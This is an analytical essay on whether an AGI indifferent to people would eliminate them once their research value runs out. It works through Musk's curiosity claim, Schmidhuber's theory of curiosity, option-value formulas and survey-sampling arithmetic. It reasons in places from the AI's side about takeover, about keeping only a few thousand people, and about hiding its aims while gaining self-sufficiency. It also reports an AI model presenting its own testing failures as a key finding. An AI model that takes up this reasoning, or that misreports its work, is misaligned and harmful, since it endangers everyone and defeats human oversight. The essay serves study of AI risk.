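# Would an AGI that places no intrinsic value on people have reason to eliminate them once its research no longer needs them?

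## The argument and its premises

Some people who expect AI to outgrow human control also expect it to keep humanity alive, because people are interesting to study or useful in research. Critics answer that this protection is temporary. Once an AI has learned what it wants to know about people and no longer needs their help with other research, it has no reason to spare them unless it values them for their own sake. It may also benefit from their absence. This argument rests on several assumptions, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

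The question became concrete in July 2023, when Elon Musk had just started xAI, a company with the stated purpose of understanding the universe. In a live audio talk on Twitter, he explained that he meant to make its AI safe by making it as curious and truth-seeking as possible. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quoted his reason: "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". Musk thought that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together probably hold less of interest. He concluded that such an AI would be "pro-humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI because that would require someone to decide whose morality to use.

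The essayist Scott Alexander replied within days, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the ...". He then described several ways curiosity could go badly for the people who attract it. The argument examined here develops from one of them, that a curious mind eventually learns what it wanted to know and turns to something else.

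### Musk's claim since 2023

Musk still makes the claim, but his reasons for it have changed. He sounded more resigned than confident at the launch of xAI's chatbot Grok 4 in July 2025. Hetzner reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (2025) that Musk predicted AI would most likely be good for people, said he would like to be alive to see it even if it was not, and wondered what purpose people would serve once machines did all the work.

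Musk gave a much fuller version in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that an AI that wants to understand the universe would want to see where humanity goes. Patel pressed him on why it would not prefer to make something more interesting out of the same atoms. Musk replied, "Eliminating humanity, how many robots would that get you?" He thought the AI would gain very few and would lose all the information that humanity carries. He called these outcomes probabilities, not certainties. He also said that people would not stay in control of anything vastly more intelligent than themselves, which led Patel to sum up his position as the hope that AI "just keeps us around because we're interesting".

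In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Musk had made the comparison too easy by comparing people with rocks. People may well be more interesting than rocks, but an AI that maximises interest has to compare them with everything else it could do with the same resources. If identical robots are dull, it can build varied ones. Mowshowitz also pointed out that Musk switched between two goals, understanding the universe and having interesting things to observe. The difference matters because an AI that wants to understand people can finish understanding them, whereas one that enjoys watching them might continue for as long as they keep surprising it.

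Musk repeated the curiosity claim in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson that aired in October 2026. According to 快科技's summary, *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), he said a curious AI might prefer to see humanity keep developing and spread to several planets. But in the same conversation, according to the Chinese translation in 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, he said that a superintelligence would probably not care about people at all and would leave them alone, much as people leave chimpanzees in their habitat. These predictions differ because an AI that merely has no motive to interfere with people need not want them to continue.

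Musk most recently changed his argument on 1 December 2026, in the first episode of *God Coded*, a Tablet magazine podcast that IBTimes UK previewed in *'To Optimus, We Are the Gods'* (2026). There he gave a reason to keep people that doesn't depend on curiosity. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), he argued that people are civilisation's safety net, because humanity has proved itself on Earth and nobody has yet shown that digital superintelligence is reliable. 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) reported that he also suggested giving AI the goal of maximising the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 reluctance to program morality, since freedom is also a moral value. If it worked, though, it would be a much stronger safeguard than curiosity, because the AI would directly value something in people's lives.

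### Terms

An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. A superintelligence is far better than the best people at nearly everything, including strategy and engineering. Discussions often conflate the two, but the case for worry gets stronger as an AI approaches superintelligence. An AI that only matched people would probably still find many of them worth working with, and it might lose a fight against them.

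An agent places intrinsic value on a thing if it values the thing for its own sake, and instrumental value if it values the thing as a means to something else. A hiker may love a mountain for itself but value her boots only because they help her climb it, so she throws them away when they wear out. An agent can also value the same thing in both ways. A farmer who is fond of his sheepdog as well as reliant on its work would not kill it when it grew too old to work.

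Indifference here means placing neither positive nor negative intrinsic value on people. Unlike a hostile AI, which would give something up to hurt people, an indifferent AI would give up nothing to hurt or save them unless doing so served some other end. If xAI built exactly the AI that Musk described in 2023, that AI would be indifferent in this sense. It would value knowledge, and people would matter to it as a source of knowledge.

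Research could need people as subjects, like Alexander's fruit flies, or as workers, like the technicians who look after the flies. "Research value" covers both roles here, but they end for different reasons and perhaps decades apart. Subjects stop being useful when the researcher has learned enough or can get the rest from records and models, while workers stop being useful when something else does the job better at a lower price. Musk's own forecasts imply little need for human workers. He told Patel that humanoid robots would go on to build more robots, and that the digital equivalent of a person at a computer was perhaps less than a year away. In that interview, he based his hope for humanity on people's value as subjects.

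### The five premises

With these terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. The AI gives people no intrinsic value.
2. Research value is its only reason to keep them.
3. That research value runs out.
4. Once it has run out, removing people gains the AI more than it costs.
5. The AI is able to remove people, and it acts on the balance of its reasons.

If all five premises hold, the AI removes people. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Musk's remarks are objections to different premises. Premise 1 would be false if the AI's goal were to maximise human freedom. Premise 2 would be false if people served as a safety net, at least until the machines had a long enough record of their own. Premise 3 would be false if the AI never tired of watching humanity. The question about how many robots the AI would get is an objection to premise 4.

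A little notation shows how the premises fit together. Let *v* be the intrinsic value the AI gives people, *r* the research value it still expects from them, and *u* the value of every other use it has for them. Let *g* be what it would gain by their absence and *c* what it would cost to remove them, counting the effort, the risk of failure and any retaliation. The AI does better by removing people when

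*g* − *c* > *v* + *r* + *u*

Premise 1 sets *v* to zero, premise 2 sets *u* to zero, and premise 3 eventually sets *r* to zero. A temporary loss of interest is not enough to make *r* zero, because *r* counts what the AI expects to learn later as well as what it is learning now. Once all three are zero, so is the right-hand side, which contained everything that counted in people's favour. But the first three premises contain no information about *g* or *c*. If *g* is also zero, the AI has no reason to remove anyone. Similarly, an astronomer who has learned all she wants from a star would not necessarily put it out if she could.

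So premises 1 to 3 imply only that the AI has no reason to spare people. The reason to eliminate them has to come from premise 4. This gap is easy to overlook, I suspect mostly because the useless things people clear out in ordinary life are usually also in the way. The owner clears them out because they are in the way, and their uselessness means only that she has no reason to keep them.

How people might get in an AI's way depends on its other goals. People occupy land, use energy and might try to switch the AI off. The usual general reason to expect conflict is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful, such as resources and self-preservation.

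Musk told Patel that removing humanity would yield only a "minuscule increase" in robots, and he may be right. His reply works as long as the information in humanity is worth more to the AI than a few extra robots. If premise 3 is true, that information is eventually worth nothing to the AI, and then even a tiny gain is reason enough to remove people, provided the AI would lose less than that by removing them. But if *g* is tiny, a tiny amount of intrinsic value is enough to save people, so the argument needs premise 1 to hold almost exactly.

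Musk pointed out to Patel that people could exterminate all chimpanzees but have instead set up protected zones for them. Many of the people who support those zones, however, care about chimpanzees for their own sake. The comparison is therefore much more reassuring about an AI that cares a little for people than about one that fits premise 1.

The argument involves three claims of different strength. Premises 1 to 3 support the claim that the AI has no reason to spare people. If *g* is above zero, the AI also has some reason to eliminate them, though the disadvantages of doing so may outweigh it. The claim that it would eliminate them requires all five premises.

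Premise 5 combines an ability with a disposition. The ability is to carry out a takeover, in which AIs act against their developers' intentions and gain effectively all power. An AI could have this ability without the disposition. Many people could profit from a theft but never consider it, and an AI might likewise have a firm rule against killing without placing any value on the people the rule protects. Such an AI would satisfy premise 1 and still leave everyone alive.

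### What counts as elimination

Elimination here means the killing of all or nearly all people, whether the AI aims at it or brings it about as a side effect. Discussions of AI and human survival tend to blur at least five outcomes:

- Extinction, in which nobody survives.
- Mass death with survivors. Some people live on, perhaps because finding the last of them is not worth the trouble. When Musk said in December 2026 that the risk of superintelligence destroying all or nearly all of humanity was not zero, as 凤凰网 reported, his words covered both this outcome and extinction.
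- A small captive population. Alexander imagined people in tanks, and Shin was reminded of the 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer has killed everyone except five people, whom it tortures.
- Brain scans in place of bodies. The AI records what is in people's heads and destroys the rest, which is roughly what Alexander predicted a maximally curious superintelligence would do.
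- Disempowerment, the permanent loss of people's control over their future, with people still alive. Musk expects something close to this. Asked by the editor of The Economist in July 2026 whether people would still be in charge in ten years, he called it unlikely, as 赵 reported in *马斯克最新访谈*.

Disempowering people does not in itself eliminate them. Keeping a captive population would amount to elimination, though, if the AI killed nearly everyone else in the process. Research value may not protect most people even while it lasts, because an AI that found people fascinating could still need only a sample of the eight billion for its research.

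Brain scans are the hardest case to classify. Some philosophers would say that people survive if the AI runs their scans as conscious minds, but hardly anyone would say so if it only stores the scans as data. Both outcomes count as elimination here because every human body is dead.

Premise 4 is also harder to satisfy than it first appears, because an AI has more options than killing people or leaving them as they are. If it fears that they will interfere, disarming them might provide most of the safety that killing them would, with less effort and risk. If it wants the land and energy they live on, it might confine them to a small part of both. Eliminating people therefore has to be better for the AI than each of these alternatives, and it might be only slightly better than the easiest of them even if it is much better than doing nothing.

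## People as research subjects

Musk's hope for humanity depends on people remaining worth studying. It could fail if an AI lost interest in people, or if it stayed interested but needed very few of them.

### How interest fades

Scott Alexander's answer to Musk in Astral Codex Ten used an example from animal research. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to other experiments, such as timing how long a rat struggles before it drowns. An AI might likewise spend a while studying how people flourish, then move on once it had the answer.

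*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) sets out a formal theory of curiosity in which an agent stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. A shorter description captures a regularity, as Newton's law of gravity does for falling apples. The agent's reward is the number of bits it saves each time its description improves, so it is bound to lose interest in data once it stops learning to compress them. It soon gets bored of a dark room, where it can predict everything it will see, and of random static, which it can never learn to predict.

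A fixed body of data can therefore give such an agent only a limited total reward. If the agent needs *L* bits to store the data at first, and the shortest possible description takes *K* bits, it can earn at most *L* − *K*, however long it studies. People keep doing new things, but the agent earns more only if it finds new regularities in what they do. Once it has a good general model of people, much of their behavior will be either what it expected or noise. A new science or a new kind of government might still contain new regularities. Nobody knows how long humanity could keep producing these fast enough to hold a superintelligence's attention, especially as Schmidhuber's agent also drops a subject when it can make progress on another with less effort.

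Schmidhuber has drawn much the same conclusion about people. In a 2017 interview with The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he predicted that AIs would be "super interested in us" for as long as they did not understand life and civilisation. In the long run they would be much more interested in other AIs. He nevertheless expected people to survive, because the AIs would move out into space, where there is far more sunlight. He pointed out that people are much smarter than frogs, yet there are still lots of frogs. So he accepts premise 3, at least for research subjects, and rejects premise 4. But he conceded that people have wiped out many species by accident, which makes the frog comparison much less reassuring.

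### What a curious AI would want from people

An AGI could stay interested in people and still harm them. Alexander suggested that an AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. If the most complex and unpredictable thing about people were how their fingerprints form, it could grow a trillion fingers in vats and ignore everything else about people. Or it might decide, after a thousand years of studying people, that intelligent lizards would be more interesting and use people's space for them.

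Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, make a more general version of this objection. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the book's online supplement, they imagine an AI that loves symmetry. They argue that it wouldn't spare people for their symmetrical bodies or the wheels they manufacture, because it could rearrange the atoms in people and their factories into far more symmetrical things. Even if its notion of symmetry ranked human bodies very highly, it would get more of what it wanted by cloning the most symmetrical person alive and storing the clones using as few resources as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of an AI that values truth or beauty, and that people miss this only because those words sound nicer than "symmetry".

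They use chickens to show what happens to a creature that *is* the best available means to something. People have no cheaper way to make eggs, so they keep hens, often in terrible conditions because those are the cheapest. People have also bred chickens for meat until some can no longer walk. The pressure to treat chickens better comes from people who care about chickens as well as eggs. The arrangement might not last, since several companies are already trying to make beef without cows. Research value could therefore keep people alive in conditions they would hate, and only until the AI found a better method.

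If Anyone Builds It's *Taking the AI's Perspective* applies the argument to Schmidhuber, who had suggested that an AI that seeks simple explanations would value people because they produce science and art. Yudkowsky replied at a conference in 2009 that it could instead build devices that each turn a short number, the seed, into a long stream of apparently random data, and then reveal the seed. Revealing the seed would let the AI compress the whole stream to a few bits and collect a huge reward, and it could do this millions of times a second without any people. This seems to work against Schmidhuber's formula as he wrote it, because each new seed compresses data that the AI could not compress before. A designer could try to rule out puzzles that the AI sets itself, but Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have some such loophole, something dull to people that satisfies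 the definition better than anything interesting would.

The argument is much less convincing if the AI's goal concerns actual people. An AI that wanted to know what humanity will do in the next thousand years couldn't find out from a random number generator. It would need humanity to live through those years, or an extremely good simulation. Musk seems to have something like this goal in mind when he talks about seeing where humanity goes. Building an AI with exactly that goal is a separate problem. Alexander gives the example of an AI that is curious about everything that exists but not about things that don't exist yet. It would study living people eagerly, but it might forbid them to have children, because children would make the world harder to understand. In training, this AI could behave identically to one with the intended goal.

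Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also doesn't establish the claim in their book's title. It shows at most that the AI has no reason of this kind to keep people. Premise 4 is still needed to show that the AI has a reason to remove them.

### How many people would it need?

An AI might also want knowledge only because it helps with something else. Decision theorists have a standard way to price knowledge of this kind. The value of an observation is

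(expected result of choosing after the observation) − (expected result of choosing now)

Studying people is useful to an AI only if the findings could change what it does, just as a test is useful to a doctor only if the result could change the prescription. Much of what an AI can learn about people, such as how to persuade them or how they will vote, helps only in dealing with people. An AI that no longer had to deal with anyone would have little use for this knowledge, so it would hardly keep people for that reason. What people could teach it about biology, or about how minds and civilisations work in general, might still be useful.

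Even for those questions, it would rarely need everyone. Suppose an AI wants to know what proportion of people have some trait, and it examines *n* people chosen at random. The typical error of its estimate, called the standard error, is at most

0.5 / √*n*

If about half of people have some trait, a random sample of 1,000 estimates that share with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. For 8 billion people, the error is about 0.0006 of a percentage point, if we treat everyone alive as a sample of the people who might have lived. The extra precision would seldom change a decision. Adding one person to a sample of 8 billion also reduces the error roughly 23 billion times less than adding one person to a sample of 1,000. If people's research value depended only on estimates like this, it would justify keeping a sample of humanity but not everyone.

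Some research questions need more people. If one person in a million has a trait, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 0.1% chance of including anyone with it, and the AI would have to examine about 3 million people to have a 95% chance of finding one. The whole population would include about 8,000 of them. This gives the AI a reason to examine everyone before eliminating anyone, but not to keep everyone afterwards, since it could keep those 8,000 and eliminate the rest.

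An AI would have a better reason to keep large numbers of people alive if it wanted to study societies. To learn how countries respond to famine or new technology, it would have only about 200 countries to observe. Even if they were independent of one another, which they are not, the standard error for a proportion of countries could be as high as 3.5 percentage points. A thousand people in a laboratory could not reproduce a large-scale change such as an industrial revolution. Living in a laboratory would also change how they behaved, so an AI that wanted to study free people would have to leave some free.

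Human history is a sample of one. Records preserve much of its past but cannot include its future. An AI that cared about this history for its own sake could not substitute a sample for the whole. An AI that wanted the knowledge for some other purpose would have reason to keep observing people only if it expected the next few centuries of human history to change one of its decisions, and it is hard to think of many such decisions.

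### Simulations and scans

Alexander also doubted that leaving human society intact would be an efficient way to study it. An AI might do better to dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and then run simulations, which would not have to be detailed. The video game SimCity simulates citizens as little more than sets of preferences about traffic, and an AI studying traffic could do the same.

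Social scientists already try to replace people with simulations, so far with limited success. One method is to give a language model hundreds of a real person's survey answers and have it predict that person's other answers. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested such "digital twins", based on more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans, by reconstructing 12 behavioural experiments. In an experiment on framing, where people's choices depend on how the options are worded, the twins showed an average effect of 0.94 standard deviations, fairly close to the 0.76 in real people. But the twins were almost no help in predicting which people differed from the average. In the framing experiment, the correlation between people's deviations from the average and their twins' deviations was 0.003, and the median correlation across the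 experiments was 0.028.

A twin can replace human data only to the extent that it predicts how its human differs from other people. If the correlation between the predicted and actual differences is *ρ*, even an unlimited supply of twins can reduce the variance of an estimate by at most a fraction *ρ*². The highest correlation in the 12 experiments was 0.26, so twins could reduce the variance by less than 7%. Wang and colleagues concluded that twins could not make up for a 10% shortfall in human participants.

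*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) used a different measure, the number of real people whose answers would be as informative as everything a model could generate. For questions about social opinions, the best of eight models, GPT-4o, was worth about 58 people. For predicting how schoolchildren would do on mathematics questions, no model was worth many more than 20. Generating more answers did not help, because this removes only random noise, not the model's errors about people.

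So an AI with nothing better than these models would still need people to check its simulations against, though it might not need many. Wang and colleagues used 500 real people's answers to questions about political opponents to correct a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and its average deviation from the human results fell from about 75 points to under 7. A superintelligence would also presumably understand people far better than a language model given their questionnaire answers. These experiments are good evidence that people still have research value today, but we can infer little from them about how long that will last.

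Scanning people's brains would capture much more about them than a questionnaire would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary didn't mention, it would probably make something up. A faithful emulation of the writer's brain would have the memory. To map a brain in enough detail to emulate it, researchers currently have to fix it chemically, slice it into extremely thin sections and image each one, so they can only use the brains of people who have died.

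Mapping a brain neuron by neuron is also still very expensive. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm brain to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 per neuron, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues report that images of even a small mammal's brain can fill an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. More importantly, nobody yet knows how to work out what a brain does from its structure alone. An AI that scanned everyone before solving that problem might destroy eight billion brains and be left with data it could not interpret.

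This might not stop a superintelligence for long, but it gives the AI a reason to wait, even if it expects scans to replace people eventually.

### The case for keeping people just in case

The best reply to premise 3 is that the AI might discover a new use for people after it has killed them. Turchin (2021) wrote *Message to Any Future AI* to persuade a future AI to spare people even if it cares nothing for them. He argued that an AI that spares humanity can still kill everyone later if it finds a reason to, whereas an AI that kills everyone gives up that choice. An AI that is equally unsure whether it will later want people alive or dead should therefore leave them alive for now.

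An open letter to a future superintelligence, published in 2023, develops Turchin's argument. It points out that an AI that means to turn whole planets into computers must expect to know far more later than it does now. The AI might be able to bring people back if it found a use for them, but that could well take more resources than keeping them alive. The letter asks an AI that is determined to kill everyone to at least make sure first that it can reverse the decision. It also makes arguments based on simulations, aliens and property rights, which don't depend on people's research value.

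Economists worked out the underlying idea in the 1970s to help governments decide whether to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, independently in the same year, studied irreversible choices that one might make better after learning more. Suppose a government can clear a forest now or wait. If it waits and the forest turns out to be worth little, it can still clear the land, but if it clears the land and then learns that the forest contained something precious, it cannot get the forest back. The forest is therefore worth more than its expected benefits, and the difference is its option value.

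Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, gave a partly hypothetical example of how much this can matter. Botanists had found a perennial wild relative of maize in Jalisco, Mexico. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving its habitat would lead to a valuable new crop. They put the expected future benefits of preservation at $0.763 billion and those of development at $3.111 billion. Even so, the chance to find out before choosing was worth $0.328 billion, so developing immediately was justified only if it brought in at least that much more than preservation in the first period. Their result does not require the planner to dislike risk, so an AI that cared only about averages would reason in the same way.

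We can derive a similar rule for people. Let *k* be what the AI loses on net by keeping them until it knows whether it needs them, including whatever it could otherwise have done with their resources. This is *g* − *c* in the notation of the previous section. Let *p* be the chance that it finds a use for people, *w* what that use would be worth, and *m* what it would lose by having to recreate people from scratch.

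If the AI keeps people, it can expect to gain *pw* − *k*. If it removes them and the use then turns up, it can pay *m* to recreate them and gain *w* − *m*, or it can do without them and gain nothing. It will take whichever is better, so removing people has an expected value of *p* × max(*w* − *m*, 0). Keeping them is better when

*k* < *p* × min(*w*, *m*)

The AI should keep people as long as the resources this takes are worth less to it than the expected value of having people available later. That expected value is the chance of a later use multiplied by either the value of that use or the value of the resources needed to recreate people, whichever is smaller. It is also the research value that people still have after the AI has answered all its current questions. It is zero only if the AI is certain that it will never need people, or can recreate them without using any resources.

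Suppose, for illustration, that keeping one person takes one unit of resources, so keeping everyone takes 8 billion. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of a use for people worth 2 trillion units, and that recreating them would take 1 trillion. The right-hand side is then 1% of 1 trillion, or 10 billion. This exceeds 8 billion, so the AI should keep everyone if the only alternative is to keep nobody. If it could never recreate people, the right-hand side would be 1% of 2 trillion, or 20 billion.

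But waiting can also cause irreversible losses. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of climate change, where a government that delays may avoid wasting money but cannot undo the extra warming. An AI that waits may give people time to build a rival, or may lose resources it can never recover. These losses belong in *k*, and they could make it much larger than the cost of food and shelter.

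### Would a few thousand people be enough?

The most damaging reply to the open letter appeared soon afterwards, written as advice to the AI. Its author accepted that an AI should keep people in case it needs them, but denied that it should keep all of them. He pointed out that conserving three-toed sloths requires only a few thousand sloths, not a billion, and thought the same was true of people. He said the AI could keep that many people in space habitats, but in the long run would have to kill everyone else and sterilise the Earth. He also complained that the letter gave no figures to show that recreating people would take more resources than keeping them.

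The invented numbers above make his case quite well. Suppose the AI keeps 5,000 people at a cost of 5,000 units. If it later needs billions, it can let them multiply. The population would have to double about 21 times, which would take roughly 600 years at one doubling every 30 years. Put the cost of this, delay included, at 100 billion. The expected cost of each policy is then:

| Whom the AI keeps | Cost of keeping them | Expected cost of replacing people later | Total |
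|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Everyone | 8 billion | 0 | 8 billion |
| 5,000 people | 5,000 | 1 billion | about 1 billion |

For the AI, keeping 5,000 people is far better than keeping everyone, which is in turn better than keeping nobody. Under these assumptions, it would keep everyone only if it thought the chance of needing billions of people was above 8%. Option value would therefore give the AI reason to preserve the species but very few of the people alive, which would still count as elimination.

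This reply is stronger if the AI might need human bodies or brains than if it might need a civilisation. People speak about 7,000 languages, and a colony of 5,000 could not keep more than a few of them in daily use, let alone run a stock exchange or a chip factory. Its descendants might number 8 billion in 600 years but be very different from the 8 billion people alive now. If a later use depended on that difference, waiting for the population to regrow would not restore what the AI had lost, and the table's figure for replacement would be far too low. It is difficult to say what an AI that didn't care about people would want with a living human civilisation. It might have a use for one that nobody has thought of, but the chance of that has to be large enough to justify keeping billions of people alive.

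### Could it keep records instead?

If keeping people alive takes too many resources, the AI might keep only their genomes and brain scans. A person's genome takes up about 1.5 gigabytes without compression, so everyone's would fit into about 12 exabytes. In the example, if the AI could recreate as many people as it needed from an archive for 100,000 units, the option would be worth only 1% of that, or 1,000 units. Even the colony would take 5,000 units to maintain, so the AI would do better to keep nobody alive.

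A genome would not be enough for every purpose, because it contains no languages or memories, and somebody would have to raise any children created from it. The OECD makes a similar distinction about forests, where a new forest may look just like the old one but have a different ecology. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree. Brain scans might supply much of what a genome lacks, if the AI could read them.

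The AI could test its archive by scanning a few people, recreating them and checking how well they matched the originals. Until it had done so, the rule would favour keeping at least some people alive, because the AI could not undo the loss if the archive failed. Good archives would therefore probably end people's option value eventually, though not at once, and a superintelligence might reach that point soon.

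### Could the uncertainty end?

Keeping people has option value only while the AI is unsure whether it will need them. The OECD notes that delaying a decision gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved. The same is true once it has been resolved. One reader answered the open letter in the role of an AI that cares nothing for people. This AI would keep people in some form while it was unsure of their usefulness, since doing so would take few resources. But its top priority was working out the best strategy, and it expected to finish, so its uncertainty might not protect people for long.

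This is probably right about anything the AI could settle by thinking harder or by experimenting on Earth. But other questions, such as what it would meet in other galaxies, would require observation, and even light takes about 2.5 million years to reach Earth from the nearest large galaxy. An AI might therefore continue for a very long time to see a small probability that people would have some unforeseen use.

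How much this would help depends on how many people the AI is keeping. In the example, if there is no archive, keeping everyone is better than keeping nobody only while the chance of a later use is at least 0.8%. The colony of 5,000 is worth keeping until that chance drops below about one in 180 million. A little lasting doubt could therefore protect a few thousand people almost indefinitely, but the AI would need much more doubt to keep everyone else for the same reason.

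## People as research workers and maintainers

An AI that had lost interest in studying people might still need their labor. People could choose research questions, design experiments and interpret the results. They could also do the hands-on work, such as preparing samples and running instruments. And they could maintain the AI's machines, which depends on chip factories, power stations, mines, transport and repair.

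People's research thinking and hands-on experiments contribute to *r*, the research value that has to run out for premise 3 to be true. Upkeep contributes to *u*, the value of people's other uses, so premise 2 is false while the AI depends on people for upkeep. Upkeep also matters more to the AI's survival, because losing its human researchers would slow its learning, while losing the people who run its power stations would shut it down. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach for an AI that keeps running, so an AI with such a goal can't safely remove people until it can maintain its machines without them.

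### Research thinking

AI already speeds up the thinking involved in research considerably, but it still needs people. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining research at the AI company Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reported that METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

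The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

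Even so, it was the biggest reason for a dramatic change in the AI Futures Project's forecasts of AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. That is close to 2 raised to the power 0.8, and the same calculation with METR's lower figure of 1.4 would give only about 1.3. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4%. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

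By one definition, a company has a superhuman AI researcher roughly when it would rather rely on AIs alone for research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. But a company past that point could still get more done with both. Human thinking would stop being useful for research only when it added nothing to what the AIs could do alone, which might be somewhat later.

The research group Epoch AI found that AI models still do much of its work badly. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the result of every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing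 so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found in November that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although the best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged about 82%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, used a separate test, InnovationEval, and concluded from early evidence that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

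These results are compatible with METR's. AI can double the pace of research while people still choose what to try and catch the mistakes. Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which suit AI best. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over each task once AI can do it well enough, as Epoch has partly done with simple charts. People will probably hand over tasks that need judgement last. The forecast of 2027 may well be too early, but the need for human thinking in research would give people lasting protection only if the forecast were very far off.

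### Hands-on experiments

Biology requires more physical work than AI research, where most experiments run on computers. An AI might design a thousand biology experiments in an hour, but somebody still has to grow the cells, and mapping a brain requires slicing and imaging real tissue. An AI that eliminated people before it had robots to do this work would have to abandon many questions or rely on simulations.

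Judging how soon robots could take over physical work is much harder. METR studied the development of AI models, Epoch tested work that people do at a computer, and Lifland and colleagues gave their odds for white-collar jobs. An AI could pass all these milestones and still be unable to repair a leaking pump. Musk expects humanoid robots to build more robots, but he has a financial interest in them because he runs a company that makes them.

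An AI could probably automate a well-equipped laboratory long before it could manufacture everything inside it. The microscopes, chemicals and spare parts would still come from human industry. The AI would therefore likely stop needing people for hands-on research before it stopped needing them for upkeep. Its need for laboratory workers would also directly protect relatively few people, since most have never worked in a laboratory, though the industries that supply laboratories employ far more.

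### Keeping the machines running

To survive indefinitely without people, an AI would need machines that could make and repair one another. Somebody has to replace each processor that fails, and the new one comes from a factory that needs specialised tools, very pure chemicals and a steady supply of electricity. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and those machines contain parts from many other companies.

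Automating nearly all of these jobs is not enough if the remaining ones are essential. Suppose that upkeep takes 1,000 kinds of job and that robots have a 99.9% chance of mastering each one, independently of the others. The chance that they master all 1,000 is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The AI could improve its odds of surviving without people by running a simpler economy. Much of today's economy exists to feed, house and entertain people, which would no longer be necessary. The AI might also manage with older kinds of chip that are easier to make. But in late 2026 people still staff the data centres, chip factories and power grids that AI depends on, so an AI that killed everyone now would probably stop running soon afterwards.

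A study at RAND, a research organisation, also identified this dependence. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. They concluded that nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, but that diseases or extremely powerful greenhouse gases could in principle kill everyone, though with immense difficulty. RAND's full report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), added that a capable attacker might combine several methods, according to a passage quoted in The Sociable.

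The team decided that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical factories
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it.

Vermeer included the last requirement because an AI would have to keep acting after society began to collapse in order to reach the remaining survivors. Elimination is easier than extinction because it would not require reaching all of them. By his figures, a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and an AI might accept that. But 800,000 scattered survivors could not keep its chip factories running. An AI that wanted to survive would therefore need to support itself indefinitely, which is stricter than Vermeer's requirement that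 it support itself until it had killed every survivor.

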